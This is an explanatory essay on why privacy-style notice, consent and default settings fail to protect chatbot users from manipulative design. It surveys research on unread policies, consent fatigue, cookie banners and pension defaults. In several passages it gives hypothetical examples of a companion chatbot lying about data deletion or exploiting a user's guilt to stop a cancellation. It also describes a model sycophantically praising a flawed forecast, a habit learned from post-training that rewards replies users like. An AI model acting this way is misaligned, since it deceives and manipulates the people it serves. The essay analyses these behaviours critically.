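# Why notice and consent fail as safeguards against manipulative AI interaction design

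## What do notice and consent require, and what counts as manipulation by a chatbot?

Notice and consent is a way of protecting people by telling them what an organisation does and asking them to agree to it. American regulators usually call it "notice and choice". It began in privacy law, as part of a set of rules for organisations that keep records about people, and since the 1990s websites and apps have relied on it to get permission to collect and use personal data. Chatbot companies adopted the approach from them. A person who signs up to talk to a chatbot accepts terms of service, reads or skips a privacy policy, and later sees labels, settings and reminders based on the same assumption that people who know what a service does can protect themselves.

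Unlike a database, a chatbot can argue with users, flatter them, or plead with them not to leave, and it can do so differently for each person. Whether notice and consent offer any protection against this depends on what valid consent requires and which kinds of influence people need protection from.

### From record-keeping to the "I agree" button

In spring 1972, a committee of officials, lawyers, state legislators and academics began meeting to advise the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) on computerised records. One member was Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had written ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, a few years before. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), concluded that computers were making it far easier for organisations to affect people through their records than for people to influence those records.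 It proposed a federal code based on five principles.

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- A person must be able to find out what a record contains and how the organisation uses it.
- A person must be able to stop an organisation from putting information it obtained for one purpose to another purpose without consent.
- A person must be able to correct a record.
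- The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must guard against misuse.

Only one of these mentions consent. The ban on secret systems and the duty of reliability apply to the organisation regardless of what the individual has agreed to, and the committee wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies to enforce the whole code. It also had a fairly demanding standard for agreement. The chapter *Safeguards for Privacy* starts from "mutuality", the idea that the record-keeper and the person both have an interest in a record, so neither should decide its content and use alone. The committee thought it fair to trade some privacy for a benefit, as long as both sides helped set the terms. A user who clicks a button at the bottom of a standard form has not helped set them.

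The principles nonetheless turned into the form with the button. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), a report to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, restated them as notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. It ranked notice as the most fundamental, because people can't object to a practice they have never heard of. Choice applied mainly to secondary uses of data, such as selling a customer's address to a marketing firm. It could be opt-in or opt-out, which differ only in the default, the setting that applies when a person does nothing. Under an opt-in rule the use is off by default, and under an opt-out rule it is on.

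The FTC hoped that companies would adopt all this voluntarily. In March 1998 it surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that more than 85% collected personal information, but only 14% of a random sample of commercial sites gave any notice of what they did with it. Two years later, 88% of a new random sample had at least one privacy disclosure. Notices had quickly become common, but it was less clear what people were doing when they "chose". *Beyond Notice and Choice*, a law article on online consent, describes the choice as typically a click on "I agree" or simply the use of the website, so a person can consent just by staying on the site.

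The FTC staff's *A Proposed Framework for Businesses and Policymakers* (December 2010) described how a model meant to support informed choices had in practice produced long, incomprehensible policies. The staff still supported choice, but they proposed to stop asking people about routine matters, such as passing on an address to deliver a parcel, and to ask the remaining questions when a person is making a decision.

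The FTC broke more sharply with notice and choice under Lina Khan, its chair from 2021 to January 2025. Khan, Levine and Nguyen, in *After Notice and Choice* (2025), treat the old framework as self-regulation that left the public exposed, and describe how the agency turned to direct limits on what companies may do with data. They concede that a new administration makes the agency's direction uncertain. They are also defending their own record, but Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, reports that privacy scholars are abandoning the consent paradigm "in droves" because of evidence that it does very little for privacy.

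### The European definition

The European Union kept consent but made it harder to obtain. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires a company that relies on consent to be able to show that the person gave it. When a written declaration also covers other matters, the request for consent must stand out from them.

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains these requirements. "Freely given" means that a person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it, so a photo-editing app may not withhold its editing tools from someone who declines to share a location. "Specific" means that the company must ask separately for each purpose,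 and "improving user experience" is too vague to count as one. "Informed" means that the company has explained beforehand who it is, what data it wants and why, and that the person may withdraw. "Unambiguous" means that the person must take a clear action to agree. Silence, scrolling down a page and leaving a pre-ticked box alone do not count. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

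This standard is much stricter than treating a click on "I agree" or staying on the page as consent. But it covers only the processing of personal data, and a company may not need consent even for that, because consent is only one of several legal grounds. A company that wants to rely on consent to store what a user has written about their depression needs an express statement, because health data fall under the stricter rule of explicit consent. The user can give a statement that meets all four elements without agreeing to anything about how the chatbot will talk.

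### Where a chatbot user meets notice and consent

Users first encounter notice and consent on the sign-up screen, where a single click often accepts both the terms of service and the privacy policy. They then see an AI label, which some laws now require, stating that the speaker is a machine. The memory and data settings, which are in a menu, control whether the service remembers earlier conversations and whether the company may train later models on them. A user who never opens the menu keeps the company's defaults. Some services also show a break reminder during long sessions.

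For minors, the safeguard is parental consent. Landesberg and colleagues recommended in 1998 that Congress require websites to notify parents and obtain their consent before collecting a child's personal details, arguing that children generally lack the judgement to give meaningful consent themselves. According to the EDPB, children in Europe can consent alone from age 16, or from as young as 13 where a country has lowered the limit. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did so.

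None of these devices includes a request for the user's consent to being persuaded, and they offer very different amounts of choice. A label or a reminder only gives notice, leaving the user to carry on or close the app. A memory setting offers a real and reversible choice, but only about data. Parental permission gives the decision to someone who will probably never see the conversation.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

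Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot, one built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, that they want to cancel their paid plan.

The chatbot might reply that the annual plan costs less per month than the monthly one. If that is true, the reply is unobjectionable persuasion, since the user can check the prices and decide. Persuasion in the broad sense is any attempt to change what a person believes or does, including honest argument.

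Or the chatbot might use deception, which works by creating a false belief. It might reply that cancelling will erase every saved conversation tonight, when the company keeps them for another month.

Or the chatbot might draw on earlier conversations, in which the user described feeling guilty about walking out on a friend, and reply that it will be all alone once the user has gone. This is manipulation, which means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. The reply gives the user no information about whether the plan is worth the money, and it exploits their guilt. Manipulation often involves deception, but a manipulator can also use true statements, by choosing which to bring up and when.

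Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Manipulation can cost people money, but in their view the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's standing as the one who makes their own decisions. The definition fits chatbots rather well, because users of a companion chatbot may tell it about weaknesses that an advertiser would have to infer from clicks and purchases.

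Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Those who think it must argue that a person who recognizes an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, and so still makes their own decision. Critics point to cases like the blatant guilt trip, which seems manipulative even though its target knows what is going on. The companion's plea looks like one of these cases. The user may know that the speaker is software and that a company wants the subscription fee, and still feel unable to cancel. Those who insist on covertness would say that this user saw the pressure and gave in to a bad reason, and so wasn't manipulated.

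If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice that the user understood would end it, more or less by definition. But if manipulation can also work openly, a user may read and believe the notice and be no better protected. The broader definition, influence that bypasses or exploits judgement, is better for studying disclosure because it covers both cases and leaves open whether a notice works.

### Dark patterns and sycophancy

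A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. The term dates from 2010. Nguyen (2024), in *The Rebound Effect*, a speech she gave as the FTC's chief technologist, defines dark patterns as design tricks that manipulate consumers into taking unwanted actions. Lechevalier (2024), in *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns*, gives the stock example of a free trial that turns into a paid subscription that is hard to cancel. Designers call this a "roach motel". The provider's benefit matters to the definition because every layout steers people somewhat. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level also steers diners, but presumably for their own good.

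The company that wants a user's consent also designs the screen that asks for it. Nguyen, who built interfaces before she joined the government, describes the usual screen as a small, fleeting pop-up crammed with policy text, with a checkbox or an "I agree" button. So the request for consent can itself be a dark pattern, the kind of design that consent is supposed to guard against.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. For example, a user pastes in a business plan whose revenue forecast contains an arithmetic error, and the model calls the forecast realistic. An investigator can usually photograph the screen that contains a dark pattern, but sycophancy occurs in the wording of replies, which vary by user and by day.

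It also fits awkwardly with the idea of a manipulator as someone who means to steer another person. Possibly nobody at the company wanted the model to praise bad forecasts. This behaviour can emerge from post-training, the stage after a language model's first general training that shapes how it behaves towards users, if that stage rewards replies that users like. The person with the business plan is misled either way, which is a reason to judge a chatbot's influence by how it works on people and to treat its makers' intentions as a separate question.

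### Five conditions for consent that protects

The five conditions below are a working test for when agreement protects the person who gives it. They draw partly on law, though no statute sets them out in this form, and partly on the ethics of informed consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, a founding statement of American research ethics, asks that a volunteer receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. The GDPR's elements are all-or-nothing, but these conditions can be met by degrees, and how fully consent should meet them presumably depends on how much harm the practice can do.

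1. The person notices the request. This is the point of the GDPR's rule that a request must stand out from its surroundings, and Landesberg and colleagues likewise wanted disclosures to be unavoidable. A clause deep inside the terms of service fails.

2. The person understands it. This takes more than plain words. Someone who reads that a service "personalises responses" may follow the sentence perfectly and still have no idea that tonight's reply will draw on something they confessed last month.

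3. The person can refuse at little cost. For most apps the cost of refusing is a lost service. With a companion chatbot it may be the loss of what feels like a relationship, built up over months, that the user cannot take elsewhere.

4. The person agrees to something fixed at that moment. A patient who signs for an operation on the left knee has not agreed to one on the right. In the same spirit the FTC staff wanted companies to obtain fresh consent before putting old data to a materially different use. A chatbot's replies do not exist yet when the user signs up, and the company may replace the model behind them next month.

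5. The person keeps a judgement that the practice itself does not alter. Surgeons ask before the sedative goes in. The GDPR's four elements include nothing quite like this, probably because storing a record about someone does not ordinarily change that person's mind. Conversation does. Teachers and friends change people's judgement as well, so the condition cannot demand a mind that nobody has touched; it asks whether the person could still look at the practice and turn it down. A user whose chatbot has spent half a year praising their instincts, and who now has to decide whether to go on listening to it, will be relying on those same instincts.

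## Do people read notices, and what happens when they are asked again and again?

The first two conditions for protective consent are that a person notices the request and understands it. Since the 2000s, researchers have tested whether people meet these conditions with software licences, privacy policies and cookie banners. Chatbot companies put the same kinds of document on their sign-up screens, so the results apply fairly directly to chatbots.

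### How many people open the document

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used click records to track how 48,154 monthly visitors browsed the websites of 90 online software companies, so the results do not depend on what shoppers say about their own habits. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that sets the terms for using a program, and most of those read no more than a small portion of it.

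The finding matters for an argument that economists often make against regulating standard contracts. They argue that in a competitive market not everybody has to read the terms, because a few careful buyers who walk away from bad ones are enough to discipline the seller. Bakos and colleagues call this the "informed minority" hypothesis in a 2009 version of the paper. But suppose 10,000 people visit a shop and 15 of them open the licence. The seller can lose at most 15 sales over a harsh term, and can enforce it against everyone else who buys. So few readers can't discipline the seller by themselves, though reviewers and journalists can still spread the word.

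Software shoppers in the 2000s may have overlooked the licence because they could buy without seeing it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) presented the documents to people as they signed up for a service. They invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the documents spent an average of 73 seconds on the privacy policy and 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken about 30 and 16 minutes to read at a normal adult speed.

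The researchers had planted some absurd clauses. One, which Sovern quotes, made users assign their first-born child to the network and kept the agreement enforceable until 2050 for users who had no children yet. According to IBTimes UK, 98% of participants missed it.

The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, who may have trusted anything sent through their university. But age does not seem to explain the result. *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, a post on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog, reports that when the same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. The 83% in the title accepted terms that required them to give up an organ.

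### What reading would cost

It would be a mistake to put all this down to laziness. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how long a conscientious person would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year. The calculation is simple:

hours per year = (policies per year × words per policy) ÷ (words per minute × 60)

According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, the average American visited an estimated 1,462 websites a year, and the average policy on the 75 most popular sites ran to about 2,500 words, or ten minutes of reading at 250 words per minute. Reading a policy of that length for every site visited would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

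The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Techdirt's *To Read All Of The Privacy Policies You Encounter* (2012) gives a range of 144 to 7,669 words for the policies and mentions a lower estimate of 154 hours. The calculation also assumes that a person reads each policy once and that it doesn't change during the year. Policies may well have grown since. In *Privacy policy comparison reveals half have poor readability*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE analysed 75 common policies and found an average of around 4,000 words. At that length, and with the original number of websites, the same formula gives about 390 hours.

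Even the lowest of these figures is close to four working weeks. Most people would be foolish to spend that much time on documents they can't negotiate.

### Why careful readers still can't add up the risks

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even someone who read every notice could not protect themselves by deciding case by case. There are too many organisations to deal with one at a time. The deeper problem, which Solove calls aggregation, is that harm often comes from combining information a person gave to different companies at different times, even though each piece may have been harmless alone.

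A person might tell a recipe app that they avoid salt, let a fitness app count their steps, and share their trips with a map service. Each decision looks sensible. A data broker who obtains all three records, and sees that some trips end at a cardiology clinic, can guess that the person has a heart condition. The person could not have weighed this risk when they agreed to the first app's terms, because it depended on later decisions and on a buyer they had never heard of. Reading more carefully would not have helped, since no single policy describes the combination.

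Solove did not conclude that the law should abandon consent. People want different things, so a law that forbids a use of data also denies it to people who would have welcomed it. The dilemma in his title is that consent often fails to give people control, but the obvious alternatives take choices away from them.

A chatbot service can aggregate personal details within a single account. A user mentions poor sleep in March, a divorce in May and a debt in June, each time because it helps with the question at hand. If the service stores all three, it has a fairly complete picture of when this person is easiest to influence, and the user never had to decide whether to share that picture.

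### Whether simpler notices help

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether shorter, clearer privacy notices solve the problem of long ones, in a setting where people had good reason to care. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the researchers built a fake online survey that asked respondents about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the privacy notice. All six described the same policy but differed in how far they followed best-practice guidelines, such as using clear titles, concrete examples, active language and an easy-to-read font.

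Ben-Shahar and Chilton concluded that no simplification technique improved people's understanding of privacy disclosures or changed their behavior, according to a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). One possible reason is that people do not read a policy as lawyers do. The law school's article reports a scholar's observation that lay readers mix the text with their own experience and beliefs, and may assume that a practice that makes them uncomfortable is legal anyway.

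However, presentation can make a real difference to whether people engage with terms and understand them, according to a 2019 guide for businesses from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to policy. The team ran six online experiments for the UK government on how to present terms and privacy policies. Its literature review, *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), lists promising techniques, including summary tables, icons, explanations shown when they become relevant, and a stated reading time. The team's technical report on the experiments also cites earlier studies in which opening rates ranged from under 1% to roughly 20%.

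These results conflict less than they seem to. People can score better on a comprehension test without changing what they agree to, and Ben-Shahar and Chilton measured behaviour as well as knowledge. A good summary can probably help someone who has already stopped to look at it. Getting people to stop is harder, and a technique that works in a single online experiment may work less well once every website uses it.

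### What repetition does to attention

Consent fatigue is the decline in people's attention and care when they are repeatedly asked to agree. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell looked for it in *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a field experiment with about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They showed users a consent dialog in twelve versions. Some resembled a licence agreement, while others used polite wording and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary.

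Users agreed more often the more the consent dialog looked like a licence agreement, and less often when it was polite or openly voluntary. Over half answered within eight seconds, too quickly to have read the text. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of unavoidable licence screens had trained people to click "accept" on anything similar, even people who cared enough about privacy to install a special tool.

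Böhme and Köpsell's results suggest habituation, but they did not follow the same people through repeated requests. They inferred habituation from the dialog's resemblance to a licence agreement and from how fast people answered. Some users may have reasoned that such a screen is compulsory and that refusing would stop the program from running.

Anthony Vance and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of repetition in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In a laboratory experiment, they used brain imaging and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to warnings fell with repeated exposure and recovered only partly between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks went on, though the decline was slower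 when the researchers kept changing the warning's appearance. The standard warning did not become more confusing or deceptive, so the decline is fairly clean evidence of fatigue.

### Fatigue or bad design?

Much of the best-known research on cookie banners does not measure consent fatigue, although the banners are the usual example of it. EU law generally requires websites to get consent for cookies, which are small files stored on a visitor's device, often to track the visitor.

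In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues report three experiments on cookie consent banners with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They varied where the banner appeared, how many choices it offered and whether its design pushed visitors towards accepting. Visitors were most likely to interact with a banner at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they faced a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Designs that pushed visitors towards accepting also had a large effect on their choices. Utz and colleagues estimated that if a banner asked about each purpose separately and left every box unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies.

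In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent banners of 680 popular websites in the UK and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of European law. They then tested the eight most common designs on 40 people as they browsed.

| Change to the banner | Effect on consent |
|---|---|
| Removing the "reject" button from the first page | Up 22–23 percentage points |
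| Putting more detailed choices on the first page | Down 8–20 percentage points |
| Blocking the page until the person answers, instead of showing a banner | No effect |

Forty people is a small sample, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But the effects are in the same direction as those in the much larger German experiments, and regulators have since fined companies for hiding the option to refuse.

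Both teams changed the layout and measured the effect on consent, so they weren't measuring fatigue. A test of fatigue has to keep the layout fixed and change how often people see it. A high acceptance rate for a cookie banner could equally mean that users are tired or that the "reject" button is two screens away. Many discussions of cookie banners don't separate these explanations and treat a high rate as a sign of fatigue.

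Repeated requests and layouts that favor one choice probably make each other worse. Someone who has already dismissed thirty banners today will click whichever button is easiest, and the company decides which one that is. The two problems still need different remedies. Requiring both buttons to be equally prominent fixes the layout, so a tired person can refuse as easily as accept. But that person still isn't reading the notice, and the only remedy for that is to ask less often.

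### One answer for every website

Many reformers therefore want people to state their preference once, in the browser, which would pass it on to every website. Browsers can already do this with Global Privacy Control, a signal sent with each page request. Several US states, including California, require companies to respect it. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cites research which found that consumers would be better off setting blanket preferences. They could do so at a convenient time, rather than in the middle of another task, and would be more likely to think about their answer.

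This is a good reply to the evidence on fatigue, and it preserves part of the case for consent, because a person who makes one considered decision arguably exercises more choice than someone who clicks through a thousand banners. The Austrian campaign group noyb says in its *Open Letter* (2026) that binding signals would save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year.

Google has argued that requiring websites to obey a browser privacy signal would tie the EU to a "proven-failed architecture" (Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). This presumably refers to Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal that most websites ignored. But websites were free to ignore Do Not Track, so its failure is little evidence that a binding signal would also fail.

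A more serious limit is legal. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a peer-reviewed study from May 2026 found that Global Privacy Control could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them unless legislators clarified the law. EU law requires consent for storing a file on someone's device, whether or not anyone later sells the data.

A single signal also works only if the question is the same on every website. "May we track you?" is close to that, but it is much harder to write a question in advance that covers what a chatbot might later say to a lonely user.

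### Where the EU's cookie reform stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. In it, the Commission acknowledged that the existing approach had led to "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners", as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing. It proposed moving the cookie rules into the GDPR, exempting some low-risk cookies from consent, and requiring websites to obey automated signals from browsers (Article 88b).

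Lawyers doubted from the start that the package would end cookie banners any time soon, because they thought its exemptions were too narrow (Schöttle and Calabro, 2025, *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*). By February 2026, business groups and privacy advocates were attacking the plan for conflicting reasons, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* (2026).

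In June the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped Article 88b from its negotiating text. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes this to intensive lobbying. Nineteen organisations, businesses and academics wrote to EU institutions in September asking them to restore the article, but the Council did not. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the position member states agreed on 21 October.

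- Websites would need no consent for cookies that serve any of six listed purposes, including measuring advertisements that a company matches only to the content of the page.
- After a refusal, a website would have to wait four months before asking again.
- The cookie rules would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, the older law that governs them now, and websites would have no duty to obey browser signals.

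The first two would reduce how often people are asked, which is the right remedy for fatigue. But a person who visits 200 websites would still have to refuse 200 times, and then again every four months if the websites kept asking. None of this is law. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when the Council settled its own, and negotiations between the two cannot begin until Parliament does.

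On 11 November 2026 the Commission published another proposal that affects the same law. COM(2026) 1110, a proposed directive to simplify consumer protection rules, would amend both the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It accompanies the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a broader consumer law. Parliament and Council still have to take positions on the package.

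The Digital Fairness Act may produce more consent requests. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, would be on by default for adults, who could switch them off. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said that many adults like some of these features and that the option to turn them off must be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, predicted that it would become another stupid cookie banner, with people having to choose which addictive features to accept each time they open a website or app.

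### The privacy policies of AI developers

The documents that chatbot users agree to are, if anything, harder to read than the ones in the older studies. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), Zhen Tao and colleagues collected 74 current and past privacy policies from 11 providers in five countries. They found that the policies were substantially longer than those for other kinds of software, required college-level reading ability, and were still very vague. They also counted more than 3,000 sentence-level edits between successive versions, driven mainly by new products and by regulators. A user who read the whole policy on signing up may have agreed to a text that the provider has since revised.

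In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined what a determined reader could learn from the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The main policies were incomplete, so the researchers also read linked sub-policies, help pages and guidance that users could reach from the chat interface. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats unless the user objected, and some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. The chats could include health information and uploaded files.

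King and colleagues had a legal framework, a coding scheme for comparing the companies and far more time than any customer. They still found that the policies often left out essential information about what the companies did with chats, so they had to report several findings as what the developers "appear" to do.

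## How far do default settings decide what people choose?

Someone who clicks past a notice usually gets whatever default the company chose. Lawmakers have tried requiring defaults that protect people instead. Their confidence in this approach comes largely from research on American pensions.

### A company that enrolled everyone

In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) retirement savings plan unless they declined. Previously, employees had to sign up. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before it, at the same length of service. They found that 86% of those hired under automatic enrolment were in the plan, compared with 37% of those who had to sign up. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period for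 joining the plan, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference by itself.

The default also affected how much people saved. The company set the automatic contribution at 3% of pay, and 76% of participants in the new group contributed exactly 3%, compared with about 10% of participants hired earlier. Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had only brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of all employees in the new group would have been at 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new employee in eight would probably have joined anyway and picked a different rate, presumably a higher one in most cases.

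### Why people stay where they are put

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) discusses three possible reasons people keep defaults. The simplest is effort. Changing a default takes the mental work of deciding what one wants, and may also take a form or a phone call. People may also see the default as an implied recommendation, assuming that whoever preselected it thinks it is the right option for them. Finally, people may treat the default as a reference point. They feel as if they already have it, and judge the alternative by what they would give up.

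To compare these causes, Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap incandescent bulbs or efficient fluorescent ones, and would swap them at no extra cost. Of those told that incandescent bulbs were installed, 43.8% kept them, while only 20.2% of those told that fluorescent bulbs were installed switched to incandescent. Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing, and they tended to list more points in favour of the installed bulb and to list them earlier. This tendency statistically accounted for the default effect, which supports the reference-point explanation. Participants' own ratings of effort and implied recommendation did not predict their choices. But people can't always report accurately why they chose something, and effort was unlikely to matter much when a contractor would swap the bulbs for free.

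Elsewhere, defaults do seem to work partly as implied recommendations. In *Default as advice?*, an online experiment with 1,076 people in the Netherlands, preselecting an option in a hypothetical pension decision moved choices by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers removed the implied advice, preselection still moved choices by 11 to 22 points.

Defaults have little effect when these causes are absent. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, cites an experiment in which a default had little or no effect. Opting out was free and obvious, participants had spent no time with the default, and nothing suggested that it was advice. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, the default effect was larger when people decided quickly, and trivial or absent when they took longer. People who agree to a consent dialog within eight seconds, as most of Böhme and Köpsell's users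 did, are making the kind of quick decision that defaults influence most.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the typical spread within them:

d = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) ÷ standard deviation

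The average effect of a default was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In studies of a yes-or-no choice, this was a shift of about 27 percentage points. Results varied very widely, though. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default significantly reduced uptake. Effects were larger in consumer decisions and when the design seemed to present the default as a recommendation or the status quo. The ease of keeping the default made no measurable difference, but few studies varied it.

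An average like this may be too high if journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. A widely cited meta-analysis of all kinds of nudges found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed its data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, correcting for unpublished studies, and the average fell to 0.04. Another team's correction produced an average of −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

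This seriously weakens general claims about nudging, but it does less damage to claims about defaults. Maier and colleagues separately analysed interventions that change the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults. Their corrected estimate for this group was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions means very little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team accepted that the variation is important, and their original paper had already allowed that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did.

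A jump from 37% to 86% in a company's own records would be hard to explain away, and later studies of automatic enrolment have also found large increases in participation. But higher participation doesn't necessarily mean that people end up with more savings. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. When they extrapolated from the first year, as early research did, they estimated that these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the estimate fell to 0.6% when they included what happened later.

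The gain shrank for several reasons. Employees who had to sign up for themselves partly caught up over time. Many people changed jobs before they had earned the full employer contribution, and people who left cashed out 42% of the balances. Many also refused the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, compared with about 85% in an earlier study. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance was higher, around 60%, at plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. But the effect was still far below the early estimates when recalculated with the higher rates. Three of the five researchers had written some of the optimistic early papers, which makes the revision more convincing.

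A default can strongly affect a first decision and still have a modest effect over the years, if people have occasions to revisit that decision. Employees see their payroll deductions on a pay slip every month, but chatbot users may have no comparable reason to open a settings menu.

### The default that banks undid

Employers in the pension studies generally wanted their staff to join, whereas Willis examined a default that companies wanted people to abandon.

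When an American bank customer tries to spend more than is in the account, the bank may cover the payment and charge a fee. In 2006 the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repays within a week, the fee equals an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of all the fees. In 2010 a new federal rule made this coverage opt-in for cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases, so banks could no longer charge for it unless the customer had agreed. The regulators cited the pension research.

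They also expected the banks to resist. Customers had to take an active step to sign up, banks had to describe the fees in a separate notice, and customers who kept the default were entitled to the same account terms as those who signed up. The banks still found many ways to sell the coverage.

- They let customers sign up by pressing a button on a cash machine or posting a pre-stamped card.
- They put a screen in front of online banking that customers had to answer before they could reach their accounts.
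- They stationed staff beside cash machines, and telephoned customers who often overdrew.
- On forms for new accounts, they made accepting and refusing coverage equally easy, so that nobody kept the default just by doing nothing.

A study by the US consumer finance regulator, which Willis cites, found that 45% of the heaviest overdrafters at a group of large banks had signed up for overdraft coverage by the end of 2010. At the banks with the most sign-ups, 66% had. The default failed most often among these customers, whom it was meant to protect. It held for most customers, with only 15% of all accounts signed up, but many of those who kept it rarely overdrew and had little to gain from signing up.

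Some of those people surely wanted the coverage, since a declined card can be a problem for someone with no other money. But in a 2012 survey, over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. In another survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so partly to stop the marketing.

Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a motivated company opposes it and has access to the customer, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. More rules about how companies may ask customers to change the default would help, but they would have to cover almost everything a company says about the choice, and American free-speech law limits such rules. Willis therefore thinks protective defaults need to be combined with direct limits on the product.

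### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's tracking prompt, introduced in April 2021, is a useful comparison because the companies that want permission don't control the question. Developers who want their iPhone app to track people across other companies' apps and websites must show a box that Apple designed, with one button to allow tracking and one to refuse. They can add a sentence explaining the purpose and choose when the box appears, but they can't reword the buttons or keep showing the box after a refusal. Apple's rules also forbid them to reward people for agreeing. If someone refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the device.

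Before the change, apps could use that identifier unless a person found the setting that limited it. Analytics firms have since estimated that between about a fifth and a half of people agree, depending on whom they count. Even at the high estimate, about half of people refuse when refusing takes one tap.

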